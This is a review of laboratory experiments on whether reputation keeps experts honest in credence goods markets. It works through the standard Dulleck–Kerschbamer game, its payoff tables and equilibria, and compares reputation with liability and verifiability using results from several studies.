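# Does reputation keep experts honest? The experimental evidence from credence goods markets

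## Credence goods and how experimenters put reputation into the laboratory

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, whether it was the one needed. Car repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples; others are computer repairs, financial advice and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city. The seller is an expert who works out what the customer needs and then sells it, so experts have room to cheat and customers have few ways of catching them. An obvious remedy is reputation, since an expert who cheats should lose business once word gets round or the cheated customer refuses to come back. Economists have been testing this idea on paid volunteers for about fifteen years, and they disagree about how well it works.

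Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good", adding to a classification that the economist Phillip Nelson had drawn up three years earlier. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. Even after consuming a credence good, the buyer cannot fully judge it. A car owner whose engine runs again knows that the repair was enough, but not whether a cheaper repair would also have been enough, and driving the car for another month will not help. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, add a further difference. Better wine is worth more to the drinker, but a major repair on a car with a minor fault is worth the same to the owner as a minor repair.

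Looking back on the 1973 article, Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, name two ingredients of the problem. One is the gap in knowledge between expert and customer. The other is the saving that comes from having the same person diagnose and repair, since a mechanic who has already taken the engine apart can fix it more cheaply than a stranger could. Without that saving, customers could buy a diagnosis from somebody with nothing else to sell. (Some economists also use "credence good" for products with hidden origins, such as organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna. Buyers of those know what they want and cannot tell whether they got it, which is a different problem.)

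An expert can cheat in three ways, which *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates with a car whose cooler leaks. The repair may take only a new gasket, or it may take a new cooler. Undertreatment means fitting only a gasket when the car needs a new cooler, so that it runs for a few days and then leaks again. Overtreatment means fitting a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough, which wastes the difference in cost. Overcharging means fitting a gasket and billing for a cooler. In the short run, overcharging only moves money from customer to expert, but customers who expect it may delay repairs or forgo them.

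Field data suggest that experts take advantage of customers' ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. But researchers in the field can seldom change one feature of a market while holding the others constant. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give this as the main reason for running experiments. It is a good reason in the case of reputation, because outside the laboratory, experts with long-standing customers differ in many other ways from experts with one-time customers.

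### The standard game

Dulleck and Kerschbamer supplied the model that most experimenters have since used. In the laboratory version a round goes as follows.

1. The expert posts two prices, one for the minor treatment and one, at least as high, for the major treatment.
2. The customer sees both prices but does not know how serious the problem is, and either enters or stays out. If the customer stays out, both players collect a fixed sum, the outside option, and the round ends.
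3. If the customer enters, the expert learns whether the problem is minor or major. The diagnosis costs nothing and is never wrong.
4. The expert gives one of the two treatments. The major treatment cures both problems, the minor treatment only the minor one.
5. The expert charges one of the two posted prices, and the customer has to pay it.

The customer then learns their payoff for the round, but not how serious the problem was or, in the basic version, which treatment they received.

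Dulleck and colleagues, whose experiment had 936 participants, chose the parameter values that have become standard. The chance of a major problem is 0.5. A cure is worth 10 points to the customer, and a failed treatment is worth nothing. The minor treatment costs the expert 2 points and the major one 6. Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 11, and the outside option is 1.6 points for each side. The game lasts 16 rounds, and everybody knows this from the start. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) uses the same values, so the two experiments can be compared fairly directly.

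Participants play in matching groups of eight, four experts and four customers, who keep their roles throughout and never meet anyone outside the group.

### What honesty and fraud pay

The expert's payoff is the price charged minus the cost of the treatment given. The customer receives 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it does not, and pays the price either way. Prices of 6 and 8 are a useful example because the experts Dulleck and colleagues studied without reputation or competition chose that pair most often, about a quarter of the time.

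| Problem | Treatment | Price charged | Expert's payoff | Customer's payoff | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor | 6 | 4 | 4 | Honest |
| Major | Major | 8 | 2 | 2 | Honest |
| Minor | Minor | 8 | 6 | 2 | Overcharging |
| Minor | Major | 8 | 2 | 2 | Overtreatment |
| Major | Minor | 6 | 4 | −6 | Undertreatment |
| Major | Minor | 8 | 6 | −8 | Undertreatment, billed as major |

Honest service gives each side 3 points on average, and this equal split probably explains the appeal of these prices. An expert who always cures the problem but always charges 8 averages 4 points and leaves the customer with 2, still more than the 1.6 the customer gets by not trading. An expert who always gives the minor treatment and charges 8 makes 6 points every time, while the customer either gets 2 points or loses 8, an average loss of 3. Dulleck and colleagues exchanged four points for one euro,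 so an expert who switched from complete honesty to complete fraud would earn an extra 75 cents a round on average, in an experiment where people took home an average of 14 euros.

Overtreatment earns the expert 2 points here, while honest treatment of the same customer earns 4 and overcharging earns 6. Whatever the prices, an expert who wants to collect the high price from somebody with a minor problem earns more by giving the minor treatment and saving the 4 points of extra cost, as long as the customer cannot see the treatment.

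Customers have only the payoff in the second-to-last column of the table to judge by. A loss of 6 or 8 points can only mean undertreatment, where a major problem received a minor treatment, and a loss of 8 also shows that the bill was false. A payoff of 4 means the expert was honest, because the problem is gone and the customer was charged the lower price. A payoff of 2 is ambiguous. It could come from an honest repair of a major problem, an overcharged minor repair or an unnecessary major repair, and the customer sees nothing in that round that would distinguish them. Reputation can therefore work directly against undertreatment, but it can work against overcharging and overtreatment only through customers' suspicion.

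A selfish expert facing a stranger would give the minor treatment and charge the high price whatever the problem. Customers who anticipate this expect a cure half the time, worth 5 points on average. They will enter only if the high price is 3 or less, because a price of 3 leaves them 2 points, more than the outside option of 1.6, while a price of 4 leaves them only 1. But an expert who charges 3 and spends 2 earns 1 point, less than the outside option. No price suits both sides, so on the standard assumptions nobody trades. Any trade between strangers in the basic game is therefore evidence that some people are more honest, or more trusting, than those assumptions allow.

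### Liability, verifiability and markups

Two rules can change this outcome even without reputation. Under liability, the expert must solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Under verifiability, the customer can see which treatment the expert gave, and the expert may charge only for that one, which rules out overcharging. Experimenters impose these rules by removing options from the expert's screen.

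If only liability holds, the expert will cure every problem as cheaply as possible and always charge the high price. Customers accept a high price of up to 8. At 8, they are left with 2 points and the expert averages 4. Every customer with a minor problem pays too much, but everybody trades and gets the right treatment.

Verifiability works through the markup, the price of a treatment minus its cost to the expert. At prices of 6 and 8, the markup is 4 points on the minor treatment and 2 on the major one, so an expert who must bill truthfully will prefer to give everyone the minor treatment. Customers who work this out expect to lose a point on average, and stay out. At prices of 6 and 10, both markups are 4, so the expert gains nothing from giving the wrong treatment and the customer can expect 2 points. Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that selfish experts will post equal markups when verifiability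 holds, because customers infer the expert's incentives from the prices and refuse offers with unequal markups. The proof assumes that an expert who is indifferent between two treatments gives the right one, that all customers face the same odds, and that they cannot walk away after the diagnosis. The laboratory game builds in the last two conditions.

In theory either rule is enough, but in practice neither is easy to secure. Kerschbamer and Sutter give the example of a patient with a permanent headache, who knows whether the treatment worked but could hardly prove it to a court. A repaired car may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason, or because its owner neglected it. Verifiability is difficult too, since a mechanic who hands over the worn-out part may have taken it from another car, and few patients can check what is in an infusion. Where courts cannot enforce liability and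 customers cannot check what was done, reputation is one of the few restraints left, so the experiments without liability or verifiability matter most for judging whether it works.

### How experimenters score a market

Experimenters count each fraud separately: undertreatment as a share of customers with major problems, overtreatment and overcharging as shares of customers with minor ones. They also want one figure for how well the whole market does. Dulleck and colleagues use efficiency, the actual gains from trade above the outside option as a share of the largest possible gains. A minor problem properly treated creates 8 points of value (10 minus 2) and a major one 4 points (10 minus 6). The average is 6 points for a pair, or 3 a head. When each expert sees one customer a round, the formula is therefore

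efficiency = (average payoff per participant − 1.6) / (3 − 1.6).

If everyone trades and every expert is honest, efficiency is 100 percent. It is also 100 percent if every expert overcharges every customer, because overcharging doesn't reduce total earnings. If every expert gives everyone the major treatment, efficiency falls to 29 percent. If every expert gives everyone only the minor treatment, it is minus 7 percent, so the participants would have earned more by not trading. (When several customers can choose the same expert, the largest possible payoff is higher, since idle experts still collect 1.6, and Dulleck and colleagues allow for this.) A reputation system that halved overcharging without bringing in any more customers would therefore leave efficiency unchanged. Customers would earn more, though, which is a reason to look at fraud rates and customers' earnings as well as efficiency.

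The eight people in a matching group influence one another over 16 rounds, so their choices are not independent evidence. A customer cheated by one expert in round two may stay out for the rest of the game, which reduces the earnings of three honest experts. Careful experimenters therefore treat each matching group as one independent observation. A condition with 48 participants and hundreds of trades provides only six observations, and a comparison of six groups with six others can easily miss a moderate effect. When a difference is not significant, the number of groups is the first thing to check.

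### Three things that go by the name of reputation

In the version of the game without reputation, the computer randomly rematches experts and customers after every round and hides their identities. A customer has a one-in-four chance of meeting the same expert again, but neither will know. Experimenters have added reputation in three ways, which give customers different information.

Private histories are the smallest change. Each expert gets a fixed label, and customers can look up their own past dealings with that expert, but not anyone else's. They see the prices posted, the price charged, whether the treatment worked and what they earned. Dulleck and colleagues chose this form, arguing that real customers can always be sure of their own experience but rarely see how an expert has served others. Experts in their game cannot recognise customers, so they cannot reserve good service for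 loyal ones.

Private histories give a customer little evidence about each expert. With random matching, a customer meets each of the four experts about four times in 16 rounds. One undertreatment is enough to identify a cheat, but a customer can infer overcharging only from a run of high bills. Even an honest expert, who charges the high price whenever the problem is major, will produce four high bills in a row with probability one in sixteen, so the game is nearly over by the time a customer has reason to be suspicious.

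Public histories let everyone see the whole record. In the experiment by Mimra and colleagues, each customer can see, for every customer in every earlier round, which expert the customer visited, the prices that expert had posted, the price charged, whether the treatment failed and what the customer earned. The record still does not show how serious a cured problem was, so it contains no direct proof of overcharging either. But it is much longer, and if trade spreads evenly, each expert has about 16 entries by the end of the game. Nobody could attribute 16 high bills out of 16 to bad luck, although an expert who overcharges only occasionally would still be hard to spot.

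A rating shows later customers an earlier customer's opinion of an expert in place of the full record. In *The Value of Rating Systems in Credence Goods Markets*, Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues (2025) test a five-star scale in markets where customers can draw on their own past dealings with an expert, much like regular visits to a family doctor, and in markets where they cannot, much like a single visit to a specialist. Mimra and colleagues compare their public histories to feedback platforms such as Google Maps, but ratings are the closer match because visitors to such sites read other customers' opinions, not their payoffs. These opinions can mislead, since a customer cannot tell a necessary major repair from an unnecessary one and may well rate the expert highly for either. In *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets*, Schniter, Tracy and Zíka (2021) make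 the raters' task even harder, and more realistic, by letting diagnoses be wrong and treatments fail through bad luck.

For reputation to matter, customers must also be able to act on what they know, and the designs differ in this too. Where the computer assigns each customer to one expert, a customer who distrusts that expert can only stay out and settle for 1.6 points. Where customers choose among all four experts after comparing their prices, they can switch at no cost, and a trusted expert can serve up to four of them in a round. Losing a customer hurts an expert more when that customer goes to a rival. But choice among experts also brings price competition, so an experimenter who adds it changes both customers' ability to switch and the pressure on prices.

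The game always ends after round 16, so an expert in that round has no later business to protect, and a selfish one will cheat. Customers who foresee this will stay out of round 16 whatever happens in round 15, which leaves the expert nothing to protect in round 15 either, and so on back to the start. By this argument, private histories should make no difference when the computer assigns partners. The argument fails when customers can choose, because there are then reputation equilibria in which even selfish experts serve customers well in the early rounds. Real mechanics and doctors seldom know when they will see their last customer, so the fixed end makes the laboratory a hard test for reputation.

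Economists interpret the results in three main ways. Some hold that reputation disciplines experts, because an expert who expects customers to return or warn others has more to lose than to gain from cheating. Others hold that reputation adds little, because customers cannot see most of the fraud they would need to punish, and that a legal duty to cure the problem protects them far better. Still others argue that reputation can do harm, since an expert afraid of looking like a cheat may withhold the major treatment from a customer who needs it.

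## The case that repeat business keeps experts honest

An expert who gives a minor treatment to a customer with a major problem immediately saves 4 points. But the customer notices that the problem remains and can take future business elsewhere. People who think reputation keeps experts honest argue that this future business is usually worth more than the saving. In the laboratory game, we can calculate exactly when that is true.

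### Good treatment for nine rounds

The calculation assumes a market without liability or verifiability, in which four customers choose among four experts and recognise them from one round to the next. Dulleck and colleagues and Mimra and colleagues both show that entirely selfish experts can sustain a two-phase reputation equilibrium in this market.

| | Rounds 1 to 9 | Rounds 10 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
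| High price | 5 | 3 |
| Treatment | Always cures the problem | Always minor |
| Expert's average profit per customer | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Customer's average payoff | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Experts charge the high price whatever the problem. In the simplest version, all four customers visit the same expert, who earns an average of 4 points a round in either phase. An expert without customers earns the outside option of 1.6 points, so keeping all four customers is worth 2.4 points a round.

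In the last seven rounds, customers know that they will get the minor treatment but come anyway, because a price of 3 still leaves them 2 points on average, more than the 1.6 they would get by staying out. Every expert would treat them equally badly by then, so, as Dulleck and colleagues point out, they lose nothing by rewarding the one who served them well earlier. This reward stops the game from unravelling backwards from its last round, because customers still have profitable business to give even when nobody expects honesty any more.

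Suppose all four customers in round 9 have major problems. Curing them costs the expert 24 points, while four minor treatments cost 8, so cheating all of them saves 16. The customers then leave, and the expert forgoes 2.4 points in each of the seven remaining rounds, or 16.8 in total. The expert therefore earns 0.8 points more by being honest, which is 20 cents at the exchange rate Dulleck and colleagues used. In round 10, cheating would still save 16 points, but the future business is worth only 14.4 because six rounds remain, so the expert cheats. In round 1, when 15 rounds remain, the future business is worth about 36 points.

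The proofs in the appendix to Mimra and colleagues use the same figures, but the 16 is a worst case, since four major problems come up at once in only one round out of sixteen. On average there are two, and cheating both customers saves 8. An expert who faced three major problems in round 10 would save 12 by cheating and put 14.4 at risk, so good treatment would still be more profitable if customers went on rewarding it. In this equilibrium they do not, because their choices from round 10 onwards depend only on what happened in rounds 1 to 9. Round 9 is therefore the last round in which the expert avoids cheating regardless of how many major problems come up. There are probably other equilibria in which good treatment declines later and more gradually.

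The number of customers matters as much as the number of rounds. With private histories, an expert who has three customers in round 9 can save up to 12 points by cheating them. Their future business is worth 3 points a round, which is 1.4 more than the outside option, or 9.8 more over seven rounds. The expert cheats because 12 points is more than 9.8. An equilibrium with private histories therefore requires all four customers to pick the same expert in round 1, although they cannot talk to one another or see where the others go.

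Public histories make this easier. Customers can choose at random in the first round, see which expert attracted the most business, and then all go to that expert. In the first round, each customer has a 37 in 64 chance that at least one other customer picked the same expert, and in this version of the equilibrium two customers are enough to make an expert treat them well. A customer can expect about 2.9 points from the first visit, well above 1.6. Some coordination is plausible even without public histories, since people may simply pick the first name on the list. When Mimra and colleagues fixed the prices, 40 percent of customers went to the expert labelled A1 in the opening round, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice.

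By the efficiency measure introduced earlier, the equilibrium with all customers at one expert scores 100 percent for nine rounds and 25 percent for the other seven, or about 67 percent overall. But the same game has another equilibrium, in which experts compete only on price and undertreat from the start. Each expert posts a high price of 3 with probability 0.844 and otherwise a price that no customer would accept. That market realises less than a seventh of the possible gains. In theory, then, reputation can work among selfish experts but need not, and experiments are needed to find out which of the two patterns people follow.

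### Why the bills stay dishonest

In the reputation equilibrium every customer pays 5, including those who needed only the minor treatment. Repeat business does not reduce this overcharging, because customers cannot tell a false high bill from a true one and so can reward only low bills. An expert who wanted a reputation for fair billing would have to charge everybody the low price, even those who received the major treatment.

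That is unprofitable when experts compete on price. If the high price is 5, a lower one can be at most 4, which only just covers the average cost of treating everyone properly. The expert would earn no profit, compared with 1.6 for doing nothing. The expert would have to recover the lost profit by charging more later, but a rival could then offer the same treatment for slightly less. Mimra and colleagues conclude that no expert in such a market can profitably build a reputation for fair bills.

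Their analysis finds one case in which the threat of losing customers limits what an expert charges. An outside authority must set the prices, at 4 and 8 for the first nine rounds and at 0 and 3 afterwards, and histories must be public. One expert then serves all four customers, charging each of them 4 for seven rounds and breaking even. In rounds 8 and 9 the expert charges everyone 8 and earns an average of 16 points a round. An expert who charged 8 sooner would lose all four customers at once, because they would all see the bill.

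With private histories, that threat no longer works. A customer who receives a bill for 8 in round 3 can expect 2 points by staying with the same expert and 1.6 by giving up trade. Moving alone to another expert yields −3 on average, because an expert with a single customer has no reason to be honest. The customer therefore stays. Even with public histories, the bills do not depend on the treatment, since all customers first pay the low price and then all pay the high one. Reputation in this case holds down the average bill, but bills match the treatment only by chance.

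### When nobody knows which visit is the last

Reputation might keep experts more honest in a market without a known last round. Economists usually model such a market with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's profit relative to today's. A patient expert has a discount factor close to 1. For ordinary goods, whose quality buyers can judge after purchase, the standard result is that sufficiently patient sellers are fully honest and the market is fully efficient.

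Credence goods do not fit this result. *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets* (Fong, Liu and Meng, 2022) models a single expert who serves an endless series of customers, each of whom comes once and can look up everything that happened before. The expert has one treatment, which cures both major and minor problems, but a minor problem is not worth the cost of treating. After the diagnosis, the expert either recommends the treatment, which the customer may refuse, or sends the customer home. If the game were played only once, there would be no trade.

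A customer who accepts the treatment learns nothing about the expert's honesty, because once the problem is gone, nobody can tell whether it would have gone away by itself. Customers find out only by refusing. Fong and colleagues give the example of a patient who turns down knee surgery and tries rest and exercise. If the knee recovers, the surgeon's advice was wrong, and if it gets worse, the surgeon was honest. In the equilibrium that keeps an expert who values future business honest, customers therefore sometimes refuse the treatment, and an expert caught lying this way loses all later business.

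How often must they refuse? Let *L* be the loss from an untreated major problem, which is also the price the expert charges. Treating a major problem costs the expert *c*, and treating a minor one costs *c* − *e*. The chance of a major problem is *a*, the discount factor is *d*, and customers accept a recommendation with probability *g*. A lie just fails to pay when

(1 − *g*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *a*(*L* − *c*)*g* = *g*(*L* − *c* + *e*).

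The expert stays honest if the chance that the customer refuses and exposes the lie, multiplied by the value of the business the expert would then lose, is at least as large as the immediate gain from the lie, which the expert collects only if the customer accepts. In one example, an untreated major problem costs the customer 10 and an untreated minor one costs 1, treating them costs the expert 6 and 5 respectively, and the two problems are equally likely. Customers then have to refuse 28 percent of recommendations if the discount factor is 0.9, but only 2.5 percent if it is 0.99. If it is below about 0.71, no rate of refusal is enough to keep the expert honest.

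Every honest recommendation that a customer refuses leaves a major problem untreated, so the market never becomes fully efficient, however patient the expert. With the same numbers, it would be fully efficient at any discount factor above 0.71 if customers could judge the service's value afterwards. Fong and colleagues also find that a moderately patient expert may do better by charging a single moderate price and treating everybody. Customers then stop checking, and the waste comes from overtreatment instead. Concern for future business still makes trade possible where there would otherwise be none, but it does not remove the inefficiency.

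When experts compete, someone with a bad knee can check a surgeon's diagnosis by asking another surgeon instead of leaving the knee untreated. Fong and colleagues add rival experts and a small cost of visiting another one, and find equilibria in which customers sometimes seek a second opinion and an expert caught by a conflicting diagnosis is driven out of business. Major problems always get treated, but the experts lie a little more than a patient monopolist would. Some lying has to remain because if every expert were honest, nobody would pay for a second opinion and nothing would deter lying. These equilibria also break down as the number of experts grows, since each then has a smaller share of future business to lose.

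In the standard laboratory game, customers commit themselves before the diagnosis, so they cannot refuse a treatment or seek a second opinion. Fong and colleagues suggest running experiments that allow both. Until someone does, a defender of reputation can fairly object that the standard game leaves out two of the main ways customers check on experts.

Legal protection and reputation may also interfere with each other. Fong and Liu (2018), in *Liability and reputation in credence goods markets*, find that liability helps trade when the expert is in business only briefly, but may reduce efficiency when the expert is long-lived by weakening the incentive to maintain a good reputation. This is probably because an expert who could still earn a living under legal rules after losing that reputation has less to fear from losing it. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, summarise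 the same article's more favourable finding, that efficiency is attainable in repeated encounters but not in a single one.

### Evidence from goods whose quality shows after purchase

The most impressive experimental evidence for reputation comes from markets for experience goods, where customers discover the quality as soon as they use what they bought. Steffen Huck, Jean-Robert Tyran and their co-authors modelled such a market as a trust game. The customer decides whether to buy, and the seller then chooses whether to deliver high or low quality, with no diagnosis involved. Low quality is cheaper to produce and leaves the customer worse off than not buying.

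In *Competition fosters trust*, Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012) report that efficiency in this market quadrupled when customers could identify sellers instead of dealing with them anonymously. It still reached only a third of the maximum, which implies that it started at around 8 percent. Showing customers every seller's complete record, rather than just their own experience, had no further effect. Letting customers choose their seller, combined with minimal information about past conduct, almost eliminated the trust problem.

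*Pricing and Trust* (Huck, Ruchala and Tyran, 2007) reports a companion experiment that shows the size of the effect of choice in more detail. It recruited 288 participants at the University of Erfurt and divided them into groups of four customers and four sellers, who traded for 30 rounds, with nine groups in each of four conditions. In two conditions the computer assigned customers to sellers at random, and in the other two customers chose their seller. The price was either fixed at 55 points or set by the sellers between 40 and 85. Everyone could see the quality each seller had delivered in every earlier round.

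At a price of 55, selling high quality earned the seller 25 points and the customer 30, while selling low quality earned the seller 50 and the customer 5. If the customer declined to buy, a simple item of known quality gave the customer 20 points and the seller they had visited 15. A seller with no visitors received nothing.

| Price | Customers choose their seller | Customers who buy | High quality among purchases | High-quality trades as a share of all possible trades |
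|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 55 | No | 51% | 73% | 37% |
| Fixed at 55 | Yes | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Set by sellers | No | 36% | 60% | 22% |
| Set by sellers | Yes | 85% | 80% | 68% |

Choice more than doubled the share of successful trades at the fixed price and tripled it when sellers set their own prices. These differences are highly significant, with nine independent groups on each side. People traded at the fixed price even though theory based on selfish and fully rational players predicts no trade there, with or without choice, because of the last-round argument. Some sellers may have been honest by inclination, and a selfish seller keeps customers for as long as he imitates the honest ones.

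When customers could choose and sellers set the price, the average in the table fell to about 47 points, and a fifth of the goods sold were of low quality, compared with 6 percent at the higher fixed price. *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, the later published version of this experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, attributes the decline to customers giving too little attention to reputation when prices differ. Customers lose less from being cheated at a low price, so they take less care to avoid it.

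Mimra and colleagues object that reputation may not explain all of these results. In most of Huck's conditions, a seller gained 15 points just for being chosen, so sellers may have provided good quality partly out of gratitude. One condition in the 2012 experiment paid sellers that amount whether or not anyone chose them. There, sellers with many customers delivered low quality more often than sellers with few, whereas in the ordinary conditions busier sellers were more reliable. Gratitude therefore probably explains part of the effect of choice, though it is hard to say how much.

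### What has to be true for experts

An experience good resembles a credence good in which undertreatment is the only possible fraud. Even undertreatment is harder to detect when the seller is an expert. In Huck's market, one purchase showed the buyer whether the seller had delivered high quality. A customer whom an expert cures learns much less, because an expert who gives everyone the minor treatment still cures half of them. After three visits to such an expert, one customer in eight would have been cured every time.

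Customers must also be able to choose another seller. In Huck's fixed-price market, customers could see every seller's full record in both conditions, but the share of successful trades was 37 percent when they could not choose their seller and 85 percent when they could.

Finally, the honest expert needs a profit worth protecting, and the two kinds of laboratory market differ most on this point. At the fixed price in Huck's experiment, low quality gained the seller an extra 25 points per customer, and honest service to the same customer in the next round earned 25, so one return visit offset that gain. In the reputation equilibrium for credence goods, cheating a customer saves 4 points and an honest visit earns 1, so even with all four customers it takes seven further rounds to outweigh the largest possible saving. The difference is due to the price. If experts could hold the high price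 at 8, still curing every problem and charging everyone that price, an expert with four customers would average 14.4 points a round above the outside option, and two further rounds would be enough. But competition between experts, which lets customers leave a cheat, also tends to push prices down and so reduces the profit a cheat stands to lose.

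## The case that reputation adds little: the 936-participant experiment

In the first large experiment on credence goods, reputation had much weaker effects than in Huck's markets. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play the standard game in 16 versions, one for every combination of liability, verifiability, choice among experts and private histories. They concluded that letting customers recognise experts had little influence on the market, while requiring experts to cure the problem had a large influence. They had expected reputation to have a weak effect, because a standard result in game theory implies it.

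### Reasoning back from the last round

Backward induction means solving a game from its last move to its first. When the last round is known, it gives the earlier result that private histories should make no difference if the computer assigns partners, because selfish experts then have no later business to protect in any round.

The argument holds only if everyone knows when the game ends, a single round among selfish players has only one possible outcome, and everyone is certain that everyone else is selfish. When customers can choose their expert, a single round has several possible outcomes, which makes the two-phase reputation equilibrium possible.

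The least realistic of these assumptions is that experts are known to be selfish. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a selfish player may imitate an honest one for a while if others think honest players might exist. In the appendix to their 2009 working paper, Dulleck and colleagues apply this idea to the credence goods game. In their version, some experts never undertreat, but customers cannot tell which ones, and every expert charges 6 for either treatment. Customers never return to an expert who has undertreated them.

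A short calculation shows how long a selfish expert will go on imitating the honest ones. Cheating a customer with a major problem saves 4 points. A trusting customer is worth 4 points a visit to an expert who always gives the minor treatment, which is 2.4 more than the outside option. But random matching brings that customer back in only one round out of four, so their trust is worth 0.6 points in the next round. It is worth less in later rounds, because each round carries a one-in-eight chance that the customer returns with a major problem, gets cheated and is lost. With *n* rounds left, the customer's trust is worth

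0.6 × (1 + 7/8 + (7/8)² + … + (7/8)ⁿ⁻¹) = 4.8 × (1 − (7/8)ⁿ).

After round 2, with 14 rounds left, this comes to 4.06 points, just above the saving of 4. After round 3 it falls to 3.95, so the expert cheats. Dulleck and colleagues find the same cut-off with a longer calculation that follows all four customers. Reputation would restrain selfish experts in 2 of the 16 rounds, and only if customers are optimistic. Customers must believe that at least 52 percent of experts are honest to keep visiting in the later rounds at a price of 6.

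Even a theory that allows for honest experts predicts that reputation will have only a small effect when the computer assigns partners, so finding a small effect there is only weak evidence against reputation in general. Markets in which customers choose their expert are a fairer test.

### Results from the 16 markets

Each participant played only one of the 16 versions. The instructions used the labels "player A", "player B", "action 1" and "action 2", and did not ask anyone to think like a doctor or a mechanic. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for anonymous experts and the figure after it is for experts whom customers could recognise. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5 percent level.

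| Rules | Customers choose expert | Trade (%) | Under-treatment (%) | Over-treatment (%) | Over-charging (%) | Efficiency (%) | Expert's profit | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 45 → 63* | 53 → 56 | 6 → 6 | 88 → 62* | 18 → 27 | 2.69 → 3.21* | 1.00 → 0.75 |
| Neither | Yes | 73 → 85* | 73 → 64 | 8 → 10 | 79 → 62 | 13 → 14 | 2.36 → 2.65 | 1.21 → 0.94 |
| Verifiability | No | 50 → 60 | 60 → 38 | 5 → 12* | – | 16 → 30 | 2.58 → 2.51 | 1.06 → 1.53 |
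| Verifiability | Yes | 88 → 93 | 53 → 36 | 13 → 19 | – | 34 → 46 | 1.96 → 1.90 | 2.18 → 2.59 |
| Liability | No | 82 → 76 | – | 3 → 8 | 75 → 70 | 84 → 72 | 3.44 → 2.98 | 2.12 → 2.24 |
| Liability | Yes | 99 → 98 | – | 6 → 13 | 70 → 66 | 92 → 96 | 1.23 → 1.19 | 4.56 → 4.71 |
| Both | No | 82 → 76 | – | 3 → 7 | – | 81 → 71 | 3.10 → 2.83 | 2.37 → 2.37 |
| Both | Yes | 98 → 99 | – | 12 → 9 | – | 88 → 93 | 1.15 → 1.31 | 4.51 → 4.49 |

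The top row describes the market where customers most need protection. Reputation raised customer participation from 45 to 63 percent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent. But with or without it, experts undertreated slightly more than half of the customers with major problems. Customers earned 0.75 points a round with reputation and 1.00 without it, and they could have earned 1.6 by never trading.

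These averages include the rounds that customers sat out. Without those rounds, customers earned about 0.27 points a visit when experts were anonymous and 0.25 when they were not, while experts earned 4.0 and 4.2. Reputation therefore barely changed what either side earned from a visit. Customers did worse with reputation because they made more visits, and each visit earned them about 1.3 points less than staying out.

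It may seem odd that a large fall in overcharging did nothing for customers. The explanation is that experts with a recognisable name posted higher prices. In the visits that took place, the average high price rose from 7.28 to 7.60 and the average low price from 4.67 to 5.09. Customers received honest bills more often, but from a dearer price list, and the average amount they paid went from 7.08 to 7.14. (The size of the fall also depends on which cases count. In the 2009 working paper, Dulleck and colleagues reported overcharging of 86 percent without reputation and 53 percent with it.)

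Even without reputation, there was a good deal of honesty in this market. Dulleck and colleagues report that 27 percent of its experts gave every customer the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds, while 29 percent always gave the minor treatment and charged the high price. The counts in the article's page proofs don't match these percentages. The proofs list 13 consistent cheats out of 48, but that is 27 percent, and in the working paper 13 is the number of consistently honest experts. The number of cheats was probably 14. For the market with verifiability, the proofs list 17 consistent undertreaters out of 48, or 39 percent, but that market had only 44 experts, and 39 percent is correct for 17 out of 44. The percentages look right, but the counts are worth checking against the final published version before quoting them.

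### Verifiability and choice among experts

Reputation looks more useful where customers can see which treatment they received. With reputation, undertreatment fell from 60 to 38 percent when the computer assigned partners and from 53 to 36 percent when customers chose. Neither fall is significant, but together they are hard to dismiss. With assigned partners, overtreatment rose significantly, from 5 to 12 percent. The additional unnecessary treatments wasted about 0.14 points a visit, while the fall in undertreatment gained about 0.66, because curing a major problem creates 10 points of value at an extra cost of 4. A visit was worth 1.5 points to the customer, up from 0.5, but this was still slightly less than staying out.

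Overtreatment rose in six of the eight pairs of markets and fell in only one. Most of the increases were small, but one would expect them if some recognisable experts played safe by giving the major treatment whether or not it was necessary.

In theory, reputation has its best chance of working when customers can choose among experts, because selfish experts can then sustain nine rounds of good treatment at a high price of 5. Dulleck and colleagues found no sign that this happened. Without liability or verifiability, undertreatment was 73 percent among anonymous experts and 64 percent among recognisable ones, and efficiency rose only from 13 to 14 percent. As when the computer assigned partners, more customers came when experts were recognisable, and those customers earned less.

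Other results also count against the two-phase equilibrium. It requires customers to gather at one expert, so that losing them would hurt the expert. But experts with at least one customer had 1.54 on average, with or without reputation. Experts with more customers were not reliably more honest either. Across the markets with choice, experts undertreated 54 percent of the time with one customer, 62 percent with two and 45 percent with three, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In the equilibrium, experts also behave well early to build a reputation, then cheat late. Undertreatment did become more common over the 16 rounds, but no faster for recognisable experts than for anonymous ones.

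### The comparison with liability

Liability had a much larger effect than reputation. When the computer assigned partners, adding liability to the unregulated market raised trade from 45 to 82 percent and efficiency from 18 to 84 percent. Reputation raised efficiency by 9 points, which was not significant. When customers chose their expert, liability raised efficiency from 13 to 92 percent, and reputation raised it by one point.

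With assigned partners, liability raised the average bill from 7.08 to 7.77 points, and experts still overcharged three-quarters of the customers they could overcharge. But customers' average profit more than doubled, from 1.00 to 2.12 points. When customers could also choose their expert, they earned more than 4.5 points, and competition pushed experts' profits below what they would have earned by not trading.

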